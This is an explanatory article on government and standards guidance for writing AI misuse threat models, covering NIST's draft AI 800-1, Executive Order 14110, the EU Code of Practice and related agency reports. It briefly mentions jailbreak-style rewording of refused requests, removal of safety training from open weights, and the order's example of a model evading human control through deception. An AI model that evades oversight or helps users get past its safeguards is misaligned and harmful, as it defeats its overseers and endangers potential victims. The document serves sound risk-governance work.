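# Government and standards guidance on threat models for AI misuse

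## What a misuse threat model contains and who issues guidance on it

A misuse threat model is a structured account of who might use an AI model to cause harm, what steps they would take, how the model would help, and what the result would be. Companies that develop large AI models write these accounts, under various names, to decide what to test before a release and what to guard against afterward. Since 2023, governments and standards bodies have published much guidance on how to write them. These threat models cover deliberate misuse by people, such as fraudsters or a state's intelligence service. They do not cover accidents or harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it.

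The term "threat model" comes from computer security, where it describes how an attacker might break into a system. It fits AI misuse a little awkwardly, because the person misusing a model often doesn't need to break into the developer's systems. They can use an ordinary account or a downloaded copy of the model to get help with a crime against someone else. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses "risk modelling" instead, to avoid the cybersecurity meaning, according to the glossary of its *Safety & Security Chapter*. American officials chose "threat profile" for one combination of actor, tasks, model capabilities and harm.

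*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) explains why developers need a threat model and can't rely only on checking whether a model answers dangerous questions. It was published by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a testing centre inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A "dual-use foundation model" is a broadly capable model that could do well at tasks posing serious security or safety risks. Harming the public often takes a whole chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them. A high score on one task means little if nearly everyone fails at another because they lack equipment or materials. The developer has to write down the chain to know which tasks to test.

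Safeguards also depend on the threat model. The Institute noted that a criminal organisation and a nation state might use the same capability, automated discovery of software flaws, in different ways, and that each use needs its own profile. The criminals will probably sign up as customers, so account monitoring has a chance of catching them. A state may prefer to steal the model outright, in which case the defence depends on the security of the developer's own servers. A developer also needs a particular actor in mind to interpret a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker and try to get past the safeguards. The Institute recommended comparing the testers' skill, time and resources with those of the relevant actor, and making the testers' task easier if they fall short.

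### The parts, with an example

In a hypothetical case, a criminal group of modest skill uses a model to speed up ransomware attacks on mid-sized firms. Ransomware locks a victim's data so that the attackers can demand payment for releasing it. The case is ordinary enough that the developer of any capable model would have to consider it.

| Part | What the developer sets down | In the ransomware example |
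|---|---|---|
| Actor | The person, group or state that would carry out the misuse | A small criminal group can run attack software that others wrote but can write little of its own. |
| Motive and resources | Why the actor would act, and with what money, time, skill and access | The group wants ransom money, has a modest budget and reaches the model through a paid account. |
| Chain of tasks | The steps from intention to harm | The group picks a firm, gets into its network, spreads to the important machines, locks the data and negotiates a payment. |
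| Model's contribution | The help the model gives with each task | The model drafts believable messages, helps repair faulty code and sorts through files, but does not help to move the money. |
| Existing barriers | What already stands in the way | Many firms keep backups and watch their networks, and investigators trace payments. |
| Harm | The damage, and who suffers it | The firm stops work for days or weeks and may lose data and customers. |
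| Likelihood | How probable the harm is over some period | Criminals already carry out such attacks, so the open question is how many more would succeed in a year. |
| Severity | How bad the harm would be | One firm's loss is serious but bounded, while many attacks at once could disrupt a whole supply chain. |
| Marginal risk | What the model adds to what the actor could do anyway | The model's share is the gap between the group's results with it and its results with rented ransomware kits and older models. |

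The U.S. AI Safety Institute's profile includes the actor, the chain of tasks, the model's relevance to each task and the harm. Most other parts of the threat model come in the next step, when the developer estimates likelihood and impact for each profile. The EU Code instead divides the work into risk scenarios, followed by risk modelling and estimation, but signatories also end by estimating probability and severity.

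The expected yearly harm from the group's attacks is N × q × L, where N is the number of attacks it attempts in a year, q is the share that succeed, and L is the average loss from a success. The marginal risk is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. The success rate q is the product of the chances of completing each task in the attack, given that the earlier tasks were completed. Help with a task that the group already completes nearly every time therefore barely raises q, while help with the task where most attempts fail can multiply it.

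The Institute listed several ways in which a model can add risk, including greater scale or frequency, lower cost and better effectiveness. In the ransomware case the main effect is speed, which raises N because the group attacks more firms in a year without becoming more skilled. The threat model has to come first because a developer that tests only for uplift in skill (whether people with the model can complete a task that defeats people without it) would measure q and could miss most of the added harm.

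Barriers to misuse deserve the same care. The Institute observed that existing controls, such as those on dual-use physical materials, may affect real-world risk more than the model does. This point applies strongly to chemical weapons but only weakly to ransomware, which needs no scarce material and faces barriers that are mostly controlled by the victims and vary from firm to firm.

Marginal risk is the most debatable part of a threat model because it depends on the baseline. The Institute told developers to account for tools that actors already have, including existing AI models. This makes sense because a developer should not be held responsible for harm that would have happened anyway. But each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a long series of models could each pass by adding only a little risk, while the total risk rose far above its level before any of them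 existed.

These estimates are hard to check, so much of any threat model rests on judgement. The Institute conceded that developers may be unable to reproduce a criminal's resources or niche expertise, and that imitating an attacker realistically can be unethical or too dangerous. It also warned that developers may lack access to specialists who understand some of the most serious risks, because information about those risks is closely guarded.

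### Kinds of document and what force they have

Of the kinds of document covered here, only legislation binds developers without their consent. The main example is the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its category for the most capable general models. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the European Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

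A US executive order is narrower because it instructs federal agencies and can bind companies only as far as existing statutes allow. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines for developers who test their models, but following them was voluntary. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the EU Code of Practice as a voluntary tool that providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. A provider that declines to sign still has every duty in the Act and must prove compliance some other way. Signing makes enforcement more predictable, because the Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. However, the Code's objectives, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces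 in its *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Analysts at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, thought that the safety chapter might also shape expectations outside Europe, as a minimum standard of practice.

Voluntary guidelines carry no penalty and no legal benefit. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's document is one of these, and it is only a second draft, from January 2025. NIST's list of the centre's publications, which extends to November 2026, includes that draft but no final version.

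The Commerce Secretary re-established the centre in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, said that the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Later that month, however, the centre released a new draft for comment, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft covers how to measure the help that a model gives.

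Technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint drafting rules state that a standard imposes no obligation by itself (ISO/IEC, 2021). A law or contract can impose one by referring to the standard. Under EU law, once the European Commission has cited a "harmonised standard", a company that meets it is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers.

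Company commitments are public promises, usually made at a government's invitation. Developers made such promises at the May 2024 Seoul AI summit, and the G7 governments' 2023 Code of Conduct relies on similar ones. The main penalty for breaking them is damage to a company's reputation. In September 2026, President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to a report on ABC News.

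### "Shall", "should" and "consider"

Technical standards give "shall", "should", "may" and "must" fixed meanings. ISO/IEC use "shall" for a requirement that a user has to meet to claim conformity with the standard. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course that the drafters think particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" gives permission, and "must" is kept for constraints from outside the document, such as a country's laws. A company that never claims conformance can therefore ignore a "shall" in a standard, whereas a "shall" in the AI Act is a legal duty.

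Ignoring recommendations can also be risky. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing in the newsletter of a German commission on workplace safety and standards, warned that after an accident or a dispute, a judge might decide that a company knew about a standard's non-binding content and should have followed it.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft uses "consider" throughout, although the word is not among the ISO/IEC forms for a provision. The draft uses it in its everyday sense, so a developer that thinks about a step and decides against it has followed the recommendation. Other recommendations in the draft are commands, such as "Identify" or "Account for". Under ISO/IEC rules, such a command counts as a requirement when it appears in a test procedure. The commands in the draft are not requirements, because the Institute defined its "recommendations" as points that are often important but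 may not suit every case, and its "practices" as suggestions that a developer may replace with alternatives.

The EU Code uses different wording again. In the Safety and Security Chapter, signatories "commit to" ten broad commitments and "will" carry out the measures under them. The Future of Life Institute's overview changes many of these verbs to "shall", which makes the Code sound more like a statute than it is. For a company that has signed, though, "will" is a firm undertaking, and the Commission checks that the company adheres to it.

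How much a provision demands depends on whether it can be verified, as well as on its verb. ISO and IEC allow a requirement into a standard only if someone can verify it objectively, and they forbid phrases like "sufficiently strong". The EU Code has no such rule. Its signatories "will develop appropriate systemic risk scenarios", so they must develop scenarios, but which ones depends on what counts as "appropriate".

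### The main documents, 2023 to 2026

Older cybersecurity standards are also relevant, notably NIST's guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested using alongside its own draft.

| Date | Document | Issuing body | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management | ISO and IEC | Voluntary guidance |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | US President | Bound federal agencies, with reporting duties for some developers; revoked January 2025 |
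| October 2023 | Code of Conduct for advanced AI developers | G7 governments | Voluntary |
| December 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems | ISO and IEC | Voluntary, with requirements for those who claim conformance |
| From 2024 | Published methods for evaluating models and safeguards | UK AI Security Institute | None |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | AI companies, at the Seoul summit | Voluntary pledges |
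| June 2024 | AI Act | European Union | Binding law |
| January 2025 | *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, second draft | U.S. AI Safety Institute | Voluntary, and still a draft |
| July 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Commission, from a text by independent experts | Voluntary to sign; a means of showing compliance with the AI Act |
| November 2026 | Draft SP 2400-801, on evaluating uplift | NIST | Voluntary; open for comment until 22 February 2027 |

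## Executive Order 14110 and the agency reports written under it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order influenced threat models through its definition of a dual-use foundation model, which identified the harms that most worried officials, and through the reports it commissioned from federal agencies on how those harms might occur. It did not require developers to write threat models.

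### The definition and its three examples

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (without human labels), and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It must also perform very well, or be easily modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks.

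| Example | Actor | Task | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Non-experts | Designing, synthesising, acquiring or using a weapon | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons in more hands |
| Cyber operations | Not specified | Automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws | Powerful attacks on a wide range of targets |
| Human control | Not specified | Evading control or oversight through deception or obfuscation | Not specified |

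Only the weapons example specifies an actor, the non-expert. A model that helped a trained virologist but was useless to a beginner would not fit that example, though it might still meet the definition, because the words "such as by" show that the examples are not a complete list. The weapons example covers activities from design to use, but it sets no threshold for a "substantial" lowering of the barrier.

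The cyber example specifies a technique but not an attacker, so it applies equally to a state agency and a lone criminal. It does not cover the ransomware group described earlier, which uses a model to draft messages and repair code, not to find and exploit flaws automatically.

The human control example mostly concerns AI systems acting on their own. It would describe misuse only if a person deliberately used a model to escape oversight, and the drafters did not specify whether the person or the model does the evading.

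A model met the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" even if its developer had added technical safeguards to keep users from exploiting its dangerous capabilities. A company therefore could not avoid this classification by training its model to refuse harmful requests.

### Reporting duties and computing thresholds

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The companies had to disclose their training activities, who held the finished model's weights (its parameters), and how they protected the training and the weights from attack.

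Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests based on guidance that NIST would write. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. The biological tests concerned "non-state actors", who can be experts, whereas the weapons example in the definition concerned non-experts.

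The reporting requirements were based on computing power. A model met the interim threshold if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the general model threshold in about eleven and a half days and the biological one in under 17 minutes.

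A separate provision dealt with attackers who train their own models. It directed the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The report would include the customer's identity.

### Homeland Security on weapons and infrastructure

The order gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN weapons. The department had to consult AI companies, academics, outside model evaluators and experts from the Department of Energy. Its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished the report in April 2024 and published it in June. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the report's warning of "malign actors' enhanced ability to conceptualize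 and conduct CBRN attacks".

That description of the actor is very broad. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, did not narrow it in an interview with Scott Nover, *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, where she said she expected AI to lower barriers "for all actors". The office concentrated on chemical and biological threats because AI-assisted innovation was further along in those fields and some models already contained relevant formulas. The Department of Energy was covering radiological and nuclear threats in a separate classified report.

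According to Axios' *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity* (2024), the office concluded that AI made it easier to run experiments to design new molecules, which helps attackers as well as scientists. But some of the chemical and biological models then available failed often, invented results or relied on doubtful data. Callahan told Nover that studying the subject had been reassuring, partly because physically making a weapon remained hard. The office's response was "pathway defeat", which means finding points between the first idea and the attack where defenders can intervene. This is close to a threat model that lists an attacker's tasks in order and the barriers to them.

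Developers got less help with the details. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations* lists several recommendations, including customer checks for high-risk tools, limits on sensitive biological data in public databases, and training on CBRN threats for model testers who pass a background check or hold a clearance. The office also wanted the government to write test questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop found it unclear what that would involve. Callahan said of the companies, "They're not quite sure exactly how to do that job." The order had called for recommendations on regulating or overseeing models, but the department did not seek new powers at that stage.

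In April 2024 the department also published guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. They drew on the assessments of AI risk in each sector that the order had required (Paganini, 2024, *CISA guidelines to protect critical infrastructure against AI-based threats*). The guidelines distinguish between attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design of AI systems. The first category includes using AI to "enhance, plan, or scale" physical attacks or cyber compromises (SecurityWeek, *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks*). A utility can use this list to plan its defences, but the list is less useful to a model developer, who needs to know how much a particular model would help an attacker.

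### NTIA's test for open models

The order required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to study models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024) in July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments. For public safety, it examined the risks of non-experts using models to make CBRN weapons and of automated cyberattacks, both taken almost word for word from the order's definition of dual-use foundation models.

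An attacker who has a model's open weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't observe the retraining or take the model back. In the *Public Safety* chapter, NTIA cited research in which removing the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models cost less than $200.

NTIA counted only marginal risks. In the report's *Background* chapter, NTIA set three conditions that a risk had to meet:

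1. It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future open models, over and above those already released.

These conditions are hard to meet. If an open model writes good phishing emails, the risk is marginal only if closed models, search engines and older open models would not have helped the criminal as much. The last condition also brings back the problem that the baseline rises with each release. NTIA recognized this and warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another, but its test sets no limit on total risk.

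On CBRN weapons, NTIA concluded that no model available in mid-2024, open or closed, gave uplift over information on the internet. It cited a red-team study by RAND, a research organisation, on planning biological attacks. NTIA expected that better multi-step reasoning or specialised training data could change this conclusion. On cyberattacks, it thought the largest near-term uplift might be in phishing and other deception. It also suggested that attackers who already run regular operations could gain most from retraining a model, since they have the data and test environments. Those attackers are experienced professionals, unlike the novices in the order's weapons example.

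NTIA found the evidence too weak to justify restricting open weights or to rule restrictions out for good. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, it advised the government to monitor the risks and keep restrictions as an option. NTIA admitted that researchers mostly study models already released. Proof of danger may therefore come too late for anyone to withdraw the weights. Callahan, by contrast, told Nover that the data inside a model mattered more than whether the model was open.

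### NIST's profile and the National Academies study

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) is a voluntary guide to twelve risks of generative AI, including "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and "Information Security". The draft called the first of these "CBRN Information". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) urged NIST to rename it "CBRN Capabilities", to separate the four kinds of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), or to do both. NIST used both words in the final name and kept the four kinds of weapon in one category.

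NIST thought AI help with weapons would most likely benefit people without formal scientific training, because a language model could gather and explain public information for them. It relied on studies by OpenAI, RAND and others, which had found that models helped little more than a search engine did. NIST pointed out that the effect of AI depends on which barriers actually stop attackers, and whether access to information is one of them. For cyberattacks, NIST considered more skilled actors. It noted reports that models could already find some security flaws and write code to exploit them, and thought sophisticated attackers might build AI assistants for several stages of an attack.

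NIST restricted the profile to risks with existing evidence and left out "speculative" risks from more advanced systems. This limits its use for threat modelling, because a developer deciding what to test has to consider a model that does not yet exist. The order itself, by contrast, directed the Department of Energy to build testing tools that could handle "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities.

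The order also commissioned a study of AI and biology from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. For *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025), a committee examined specialised biological tools, not general chatbots, and asked what uplift they gave in three harmful applications:

- **Designing toxins and other simple biomolecules.** Existing tools could do this, but the committee expected any harm to remain local.
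- **Making an existing pathogen more virulent.** Tools could model some relevant features, but they lacked sufficient data and coped poorly with complex biological interactions.
- **Designing a new virus from scratch.** The committee found no tool that could do it and no dataset on which to train one.

In all three cases, someone would still have to make the agent physically, and AI tools did not necessarily make that easier. The National Academies acknowledged a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the subject, so these were largely expert judgements about the tools of the time. They are already dated, because in September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported working viruses with genomes generated by an AI model, although these viruses infect only bacteria.

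The committee had planned for such changes with an "if-then" strategy, in which a new dataset or capability triggers a fresh assessment. For example, if a model could predictably generate a new virus that can replicate, officials should assess the risk of its use in a weapon. The National Academies wanted these assessments to use realistic threat models that cover how usable the technology is, how well the product would work as a weapon, what the actor would need, and what could reduce the harm.

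### Size as a proxy for danger

A common objection to the order is that a model's size and training compute are poor guides to how dangerous it is. The agencies' own work supports this objection. NTIA observed that biological design tools with over 10 billion parameters were only starting to appear, and thought that capable tools "of any scale" belonged in the discussion. The National Academies committee treated good data, rather than computing power, as the leading sign of a new capability. The NIST profile shows how easily size can replace danger as the criterion. Its footnote defining a dual-use foundation model includes the parameter count but omits dangerous performance.

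One argument for compute thresholds is that a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins, but can measure dangerous performance only once the model exists. Crossing the threshold triggered a reporting requirement rather than a ban. The thresholds in the order were interim, and the Commerce Secretary had to replace them and keep them up to date. The much lower threshold for biological models suggests that the drafters knew one number would not suit every field.

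This is a good defence of the reporting thresholds but not of the definition, whose minimum of "tens of billions" of parameters was fixed. A small model fell outside the definition however well it performed at dangerous tasks. A specialised DNA model could cross the biological reporting threshold and still not meet the definition, because it had too few parameters, narrow training data or a narrow range of uses. A large model met the definition only if it performed well at seriously risky tasks, which a developer could hardly judge without first working out who might misuse the model and how.

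### Revocation and the AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (U.S. Code, note in 15 U.S.C. Chapter 119). This removed the basis for the reporting duties but did not automatically undo the agencies' work. Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of American dominance in AI. The National Academies study, which the old order had commissioned, came out in March 2025, two months after the revocation.

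The new order also called for an action plan within 180 days. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House encouraged open-weight models but kept the two main misuse concerns. It warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks through cyberattacks and through chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and it assigned CAISI to evaluate leading models for these risks. It also warned that AI could open new ways for malicious actors to make harmful pathogens, and proposed that federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

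*Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a national screening policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must now use certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. The policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on AI developers. Biden's 2023 order had contained a similar funding condition, but for developers its most direct legacy is its definition of a dual-use foundation model, which NIST kept in its draft guidance on misuse.

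## NIST's draft guidance: building threat profiles before training

NIST's draft guidance on misuse (AI 800-1) gives developers a procedure for working out the danger of a particular model, whereas the agencies that reported under the executive order described dangers only in general. The U.S. AI Safety Institute organised the January 2025 draft around seven objectives and put most of the threat model in Objective 1, "Identify potential misuse risk". Each objective contains practices, with recommendations for carrying them out and a list of documents that could show whether a developer did so.

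The developer starts Objective 1 before training because some decisions can't wait until there is a model to test. A thief could take the weights as soon as they exist, and the safeguards may depend on research that nobody has done yet.

### Forecasting capabilities from proxy models

Because the new model doesn't exist yet, Practice 1.1 has the developer study "proxy models", which are deployed models that may have similar capabilities. The developer collects evidence on how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful or dual-use tasks, and how well their safeguards work. Widely used and well-studied proxies take priority, but much weaker or stronger models can be informative too. If a weaker model already presents a risk, the developer should give priority to measuring that risk in the new model.

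The developer also estimates how uncertain its forecast is, based on how far the planned model differs from the proxy, how those differences will probably affect the planned model's capabilities, and how reliable and complete the proxy's evaluations are. If the forecast is uncertain and the model might need stronger protection, the developer should consider testing more often during training and planning more mitigations. The Institute also suggested giving experts access to checkpoints (versions of the model saved partway through training), so forecasting can evidently continue after training begins.

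For this practice, the developer documents which proxies it used, which of their capabilities matter for misuse, and how it expects the new model to differ from them.

Proxies work best when other developers have already released comparable models. A company building a model stronger than anything on the market has only weaker proxies, and the closest may be its own last release, which criminals have had little time to exploit. The Institute admitted that training data, computing power and parameter counts are imprecise guides to a model's capabilities. A smaller developer's best proxy is often a competitor's model, but the competitor holds most of the evidence about its misuse.

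### The four elements of a threat profile

In Practice 1.2, the developer uses the forecast to draw up a list of threat profiles. Each profile identifies the actor, the chain of tasks, the model's relevance to each task and the harm.

Suppose a fraud ring runs fake investment schemes. It has to find victims, win their trust over weeks of messages, persuade them to pay, and launder the money. A language model could write nearly all the messages and help a little with finding victims, but it would do almost nothing to help with the laundering. The harm is that people lose their savings.

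The draft's glossary defines a threat profile as including the malicious tasks an actor might accomplish using the model, whereas Practice 1.2 includes every task needed to cause the harm. A developer using the glossary's definition could leave out the laundering, which may be the step that limits how much the ring can steal.

Developers should base the profiles on real data, case studies or expert opinions, and on what they learned about misuse of the proxy models. They should then document the list, how they selected the profiles and judged the coverage adequate, and how they will update the list as new risks appear. The Institute set no minimum number of profiles and made none compulsory, so in practice developers decide what coverage is adequate and defend that decision in writing. It mentioned weapons and automated cyberattacks only as examples of what a list might include.

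### Estimating likelihood and impact

Under Practice 1.3, the developer assesses each profile by estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The estimates can be quantitative, qualitative or both. They should reflect how many malicious actors exist, how willing and able they are to act, and how well prepared society is to defend itself. The developer should revise the estimates when circumstances outside the model change, for instance if banks tighten their checks on transfers.

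The result depends heavily on what the developer thinks actors can already do. Suppose 100 fraud rings each approach 1,000 people a year, and one person in 1,000 loses $20,000, for a total yearly loss of $2 million. If a new model lets each ring approach three times as many people with the same success rate, the loss rises to $6 million and the model seems to add $4 million. But if the rings could have doubled their reach with existing models, the right baseline is $4 million and the new model adds only $2 million. A developer may have little evidence about which baseline to use.

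Practice 1.3 mainly treats existing tools as alternatives to a model, which lower its marginal risk, but tools can also raise that risk when they are used together with the model. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) made this point about biological models in its comments on the first draft. An actor might take a fairly harmless design from one model and use another to make it more dangerous. The Center wanted developers of biological models to consider such combinations. Practice 1.3 does not recommend this, although a developer could include the other tools in the chain of tasks.

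The documentation consists of a risk assessment for each profile and a comparison of past predictions with the actual impact of proxy models. This comparison is the best check in Objective 1. A developer that predicted a few hundred fraudulent accounts for its last model and then banned ten thousand should raise its next estimate. However, the Institute asked for the comparison only "when and if relevant and accessible", and a count of banned accounts excludes criminals the developer never noticed.

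### From the profile to the release decision

Under Objective 2, the developer identifies the mitigations that each worrying capability would need. For the fraud ring, these might be limits on new accounts and software that detects scam conversations. The developer records its criteria for choosing mitigations, its reasons for thinking them adequate, and the steps it will take if later tests suggest they are not. It can weigh drawbacks against benefits and consider its own tolerance for risk.

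Objective 3 concerns unauthorised access, including theft of the weights. The developer asks whether the actors in its profiles would gain much from stealing the model, and how capable they are of doing so. It should also consider insiders, who might act alone or help an outside attacker. The fraud ring has little reason to steal a model it can use through an account, unless it can't get past the account's safeguards. Some of the draft's firmest language covers models that rely on secrecy for their safety. A developer should build such a model only if it has sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access. If it learns that the risk has increased, it should adjust or halt development until the risk is under control.

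The profiles then determine what the developer tests under Objective 4. The developer starts with automated tests that need few resources and moves on to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. Testers should get the best performance they can from the model by adjusting prompts, adding software around it or fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). For each profile, the developer documents the results, the tasks it used and how they relate to the misuse it is worried about. It also describes each evaluation in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

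An appendix on measurement describes ways to test parts of a chain of tasks. If a model does badly on one necessary subtask, it probably can't complete the whole chain alone. This reasoning is weaker when a person does some of the work. For example, a fraud ring with its own money launderer doesn't need the model's help with laundering. For such cases, the appendix includes "uplift studies", in which people attempt a task with the model's help. The Institute considered these studies the only way to get a directly meaningful result when the work doesn't divide neatly between person and model.

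For red-team exercises, the developer sets the testers a goal. The Institute recommended giving them resources that match those of the relevant actor and at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have. The developer also works out the minimum level of access the testers need to succeed, from a limited online service to possession of the weights. If the real goal is too dangerous to attempt, the substitute task should be no harder than the real one, so that failure at it is evidence that the testers could not achieve the real goal.

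Under Objective 5, the developer estimates the risk that remains with the safeguards in place and decides how to release the model. If it can't manage the risk adequately, it considers modifying or delaying the release. The Institute suggested leaving a "margin of safety" because attackers keep learning after a release. It suggested a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks but gave no method for calculating the size. After release, the developer monitors for misuse and may add or revise profiles based on what it finds.

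The Institute acknowledged that this is difficult. People can use a general-purpose model in ways its developer never considered, so the list of profiles may have gaps. Test results may not carry over to real conditions, and a model that refuses a harmful request will often comply if the user rewords it. Imitating real actors may be the hardest part. A red team may have only weeks to do what a fraud ring does over months, and it can't practise on real victims. The developer can make up for this by giving the testers extra access or dividing up their task, but it can't measure how much of this help is enough.

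A developer without specialists in weapons or financial crime may also be unaware of which profiles it has missed. The Institute accepted that some objectives may not be fully achievable with current science, in which case following the practices may only bring a developer closer to them.

### What changed between the two drafts

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published its first draft in July 2024. The main differences that affect threat models are as follows.

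| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Order of Objective 1 | List threat profiles, assess their impact, then estimate the model's capabilities | Forecast capabilities, list threat profiles, then assess risk |
| Contents of a profile | Capabilities, actors and malicious tasks | Actors, the full chain of tasks, the model's relevance to each task, and harm |
| Record of experts | The experts involved and their role in developing profiles | No separate record |
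| Limit on risk | A threshold for each profile | No set threshold, but the developer considers its own "risk tolerances" |
| Red teams | External experts who are independent of the developer | Independence is one factor in choosing the team |
| If risk is too high at release | Modify, delay or cancel | Modify or delay |

The longer definition of a profile is a clear improvement, because a developer can't tell how much a model matters without knowing the other steps. The new order is more debatable. Starting from a forecast spares the developer from writing profiles for things the model is unlikely to do. But if the forecast misses a capability, the developer may never write the profile that would have prompted a test for it. Starting from possible harms, as in the 2024 draft, gives some protection against this mistake.

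Several other changes gave developers more freedom. The recommendations on release no longer include the word "cancel". An appendix to the 2025 draft does have an entry on stopping development if a model presents significant misuse risk, but the text of that entry refers to changing the plan or delaying development.

### The public comments and the Institute's response

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the 2024 draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST listed its main changes there but did not credit them to particular commenters, so most links between comments and changes are inferences.

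The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry-supported non-profit, asked whether the Institute was recommending a "marginal risk" approach, since the 2024 draft included comparisons with existing tools but did not use the term. The 2025 draft uses the term. The Forum also asked what kind of expertise developers needed for threat profiles, and suggested microbiologists, virologists and others with laboratory experience for biological threats. Practice 1.2 of the 2025 draft still refers only to "expert opinions".

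Commenters disagreed about risk thresholds. Under the 2024 draft, a developer would set a level of unacceptable risk for each profile and release the model only if the risk was within its tolerance. Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), objected that risk estimates were too unreliable to be the basis for release decisions. They preferred to rely mainly on capability thresholds. If a model reaches a threshold in tests, the developer can release it only with adequate mitigations. Risk estimates would help set the thresholds. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) instead called for more specific recommendations on risk thresholds and threat profiles.

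The Institute removed the risk thresholds and told developers to match capabilities to mitigations. This is close to GovAI's proposal but doesn't define when a mitigation becomes necessary. GovAI was right that a numerical limit is only as good as the estimate a company compares with it. Still, the 2024 draft would have had developers document their thresholds, giving outsiders a definite standard to hold them to. It is much harder for outsiders to check a "risk tolerance" that the company sets and interprets itself.

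The GovAI group also wanted advice on who should make risk estimates and how to combine them. The Institute added only that developers should consider both quantitative and qualitative methods. It also did not adopt the group's proposal that developers of the most capable models write a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under the 2025 draft, developers should explain why their mitigations are adequate, which is a smaller version of the same idea.

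METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggested more guidance on drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests and on robust safeguards. In its comments on the first draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wanted developers to consider what a model can do with external tools as well as alone. The 2024 draft referred to systems "reasonably optimized" for the test, while the 2025 draft tells testers to maximise performance. The new measurement appendix also covers tests in which the model has tools. IAPS had asked for a separate objective on responding to misuse, but the 2025 draft keeps seven objectives and renames the sixth "Monitor and respond to misuse".

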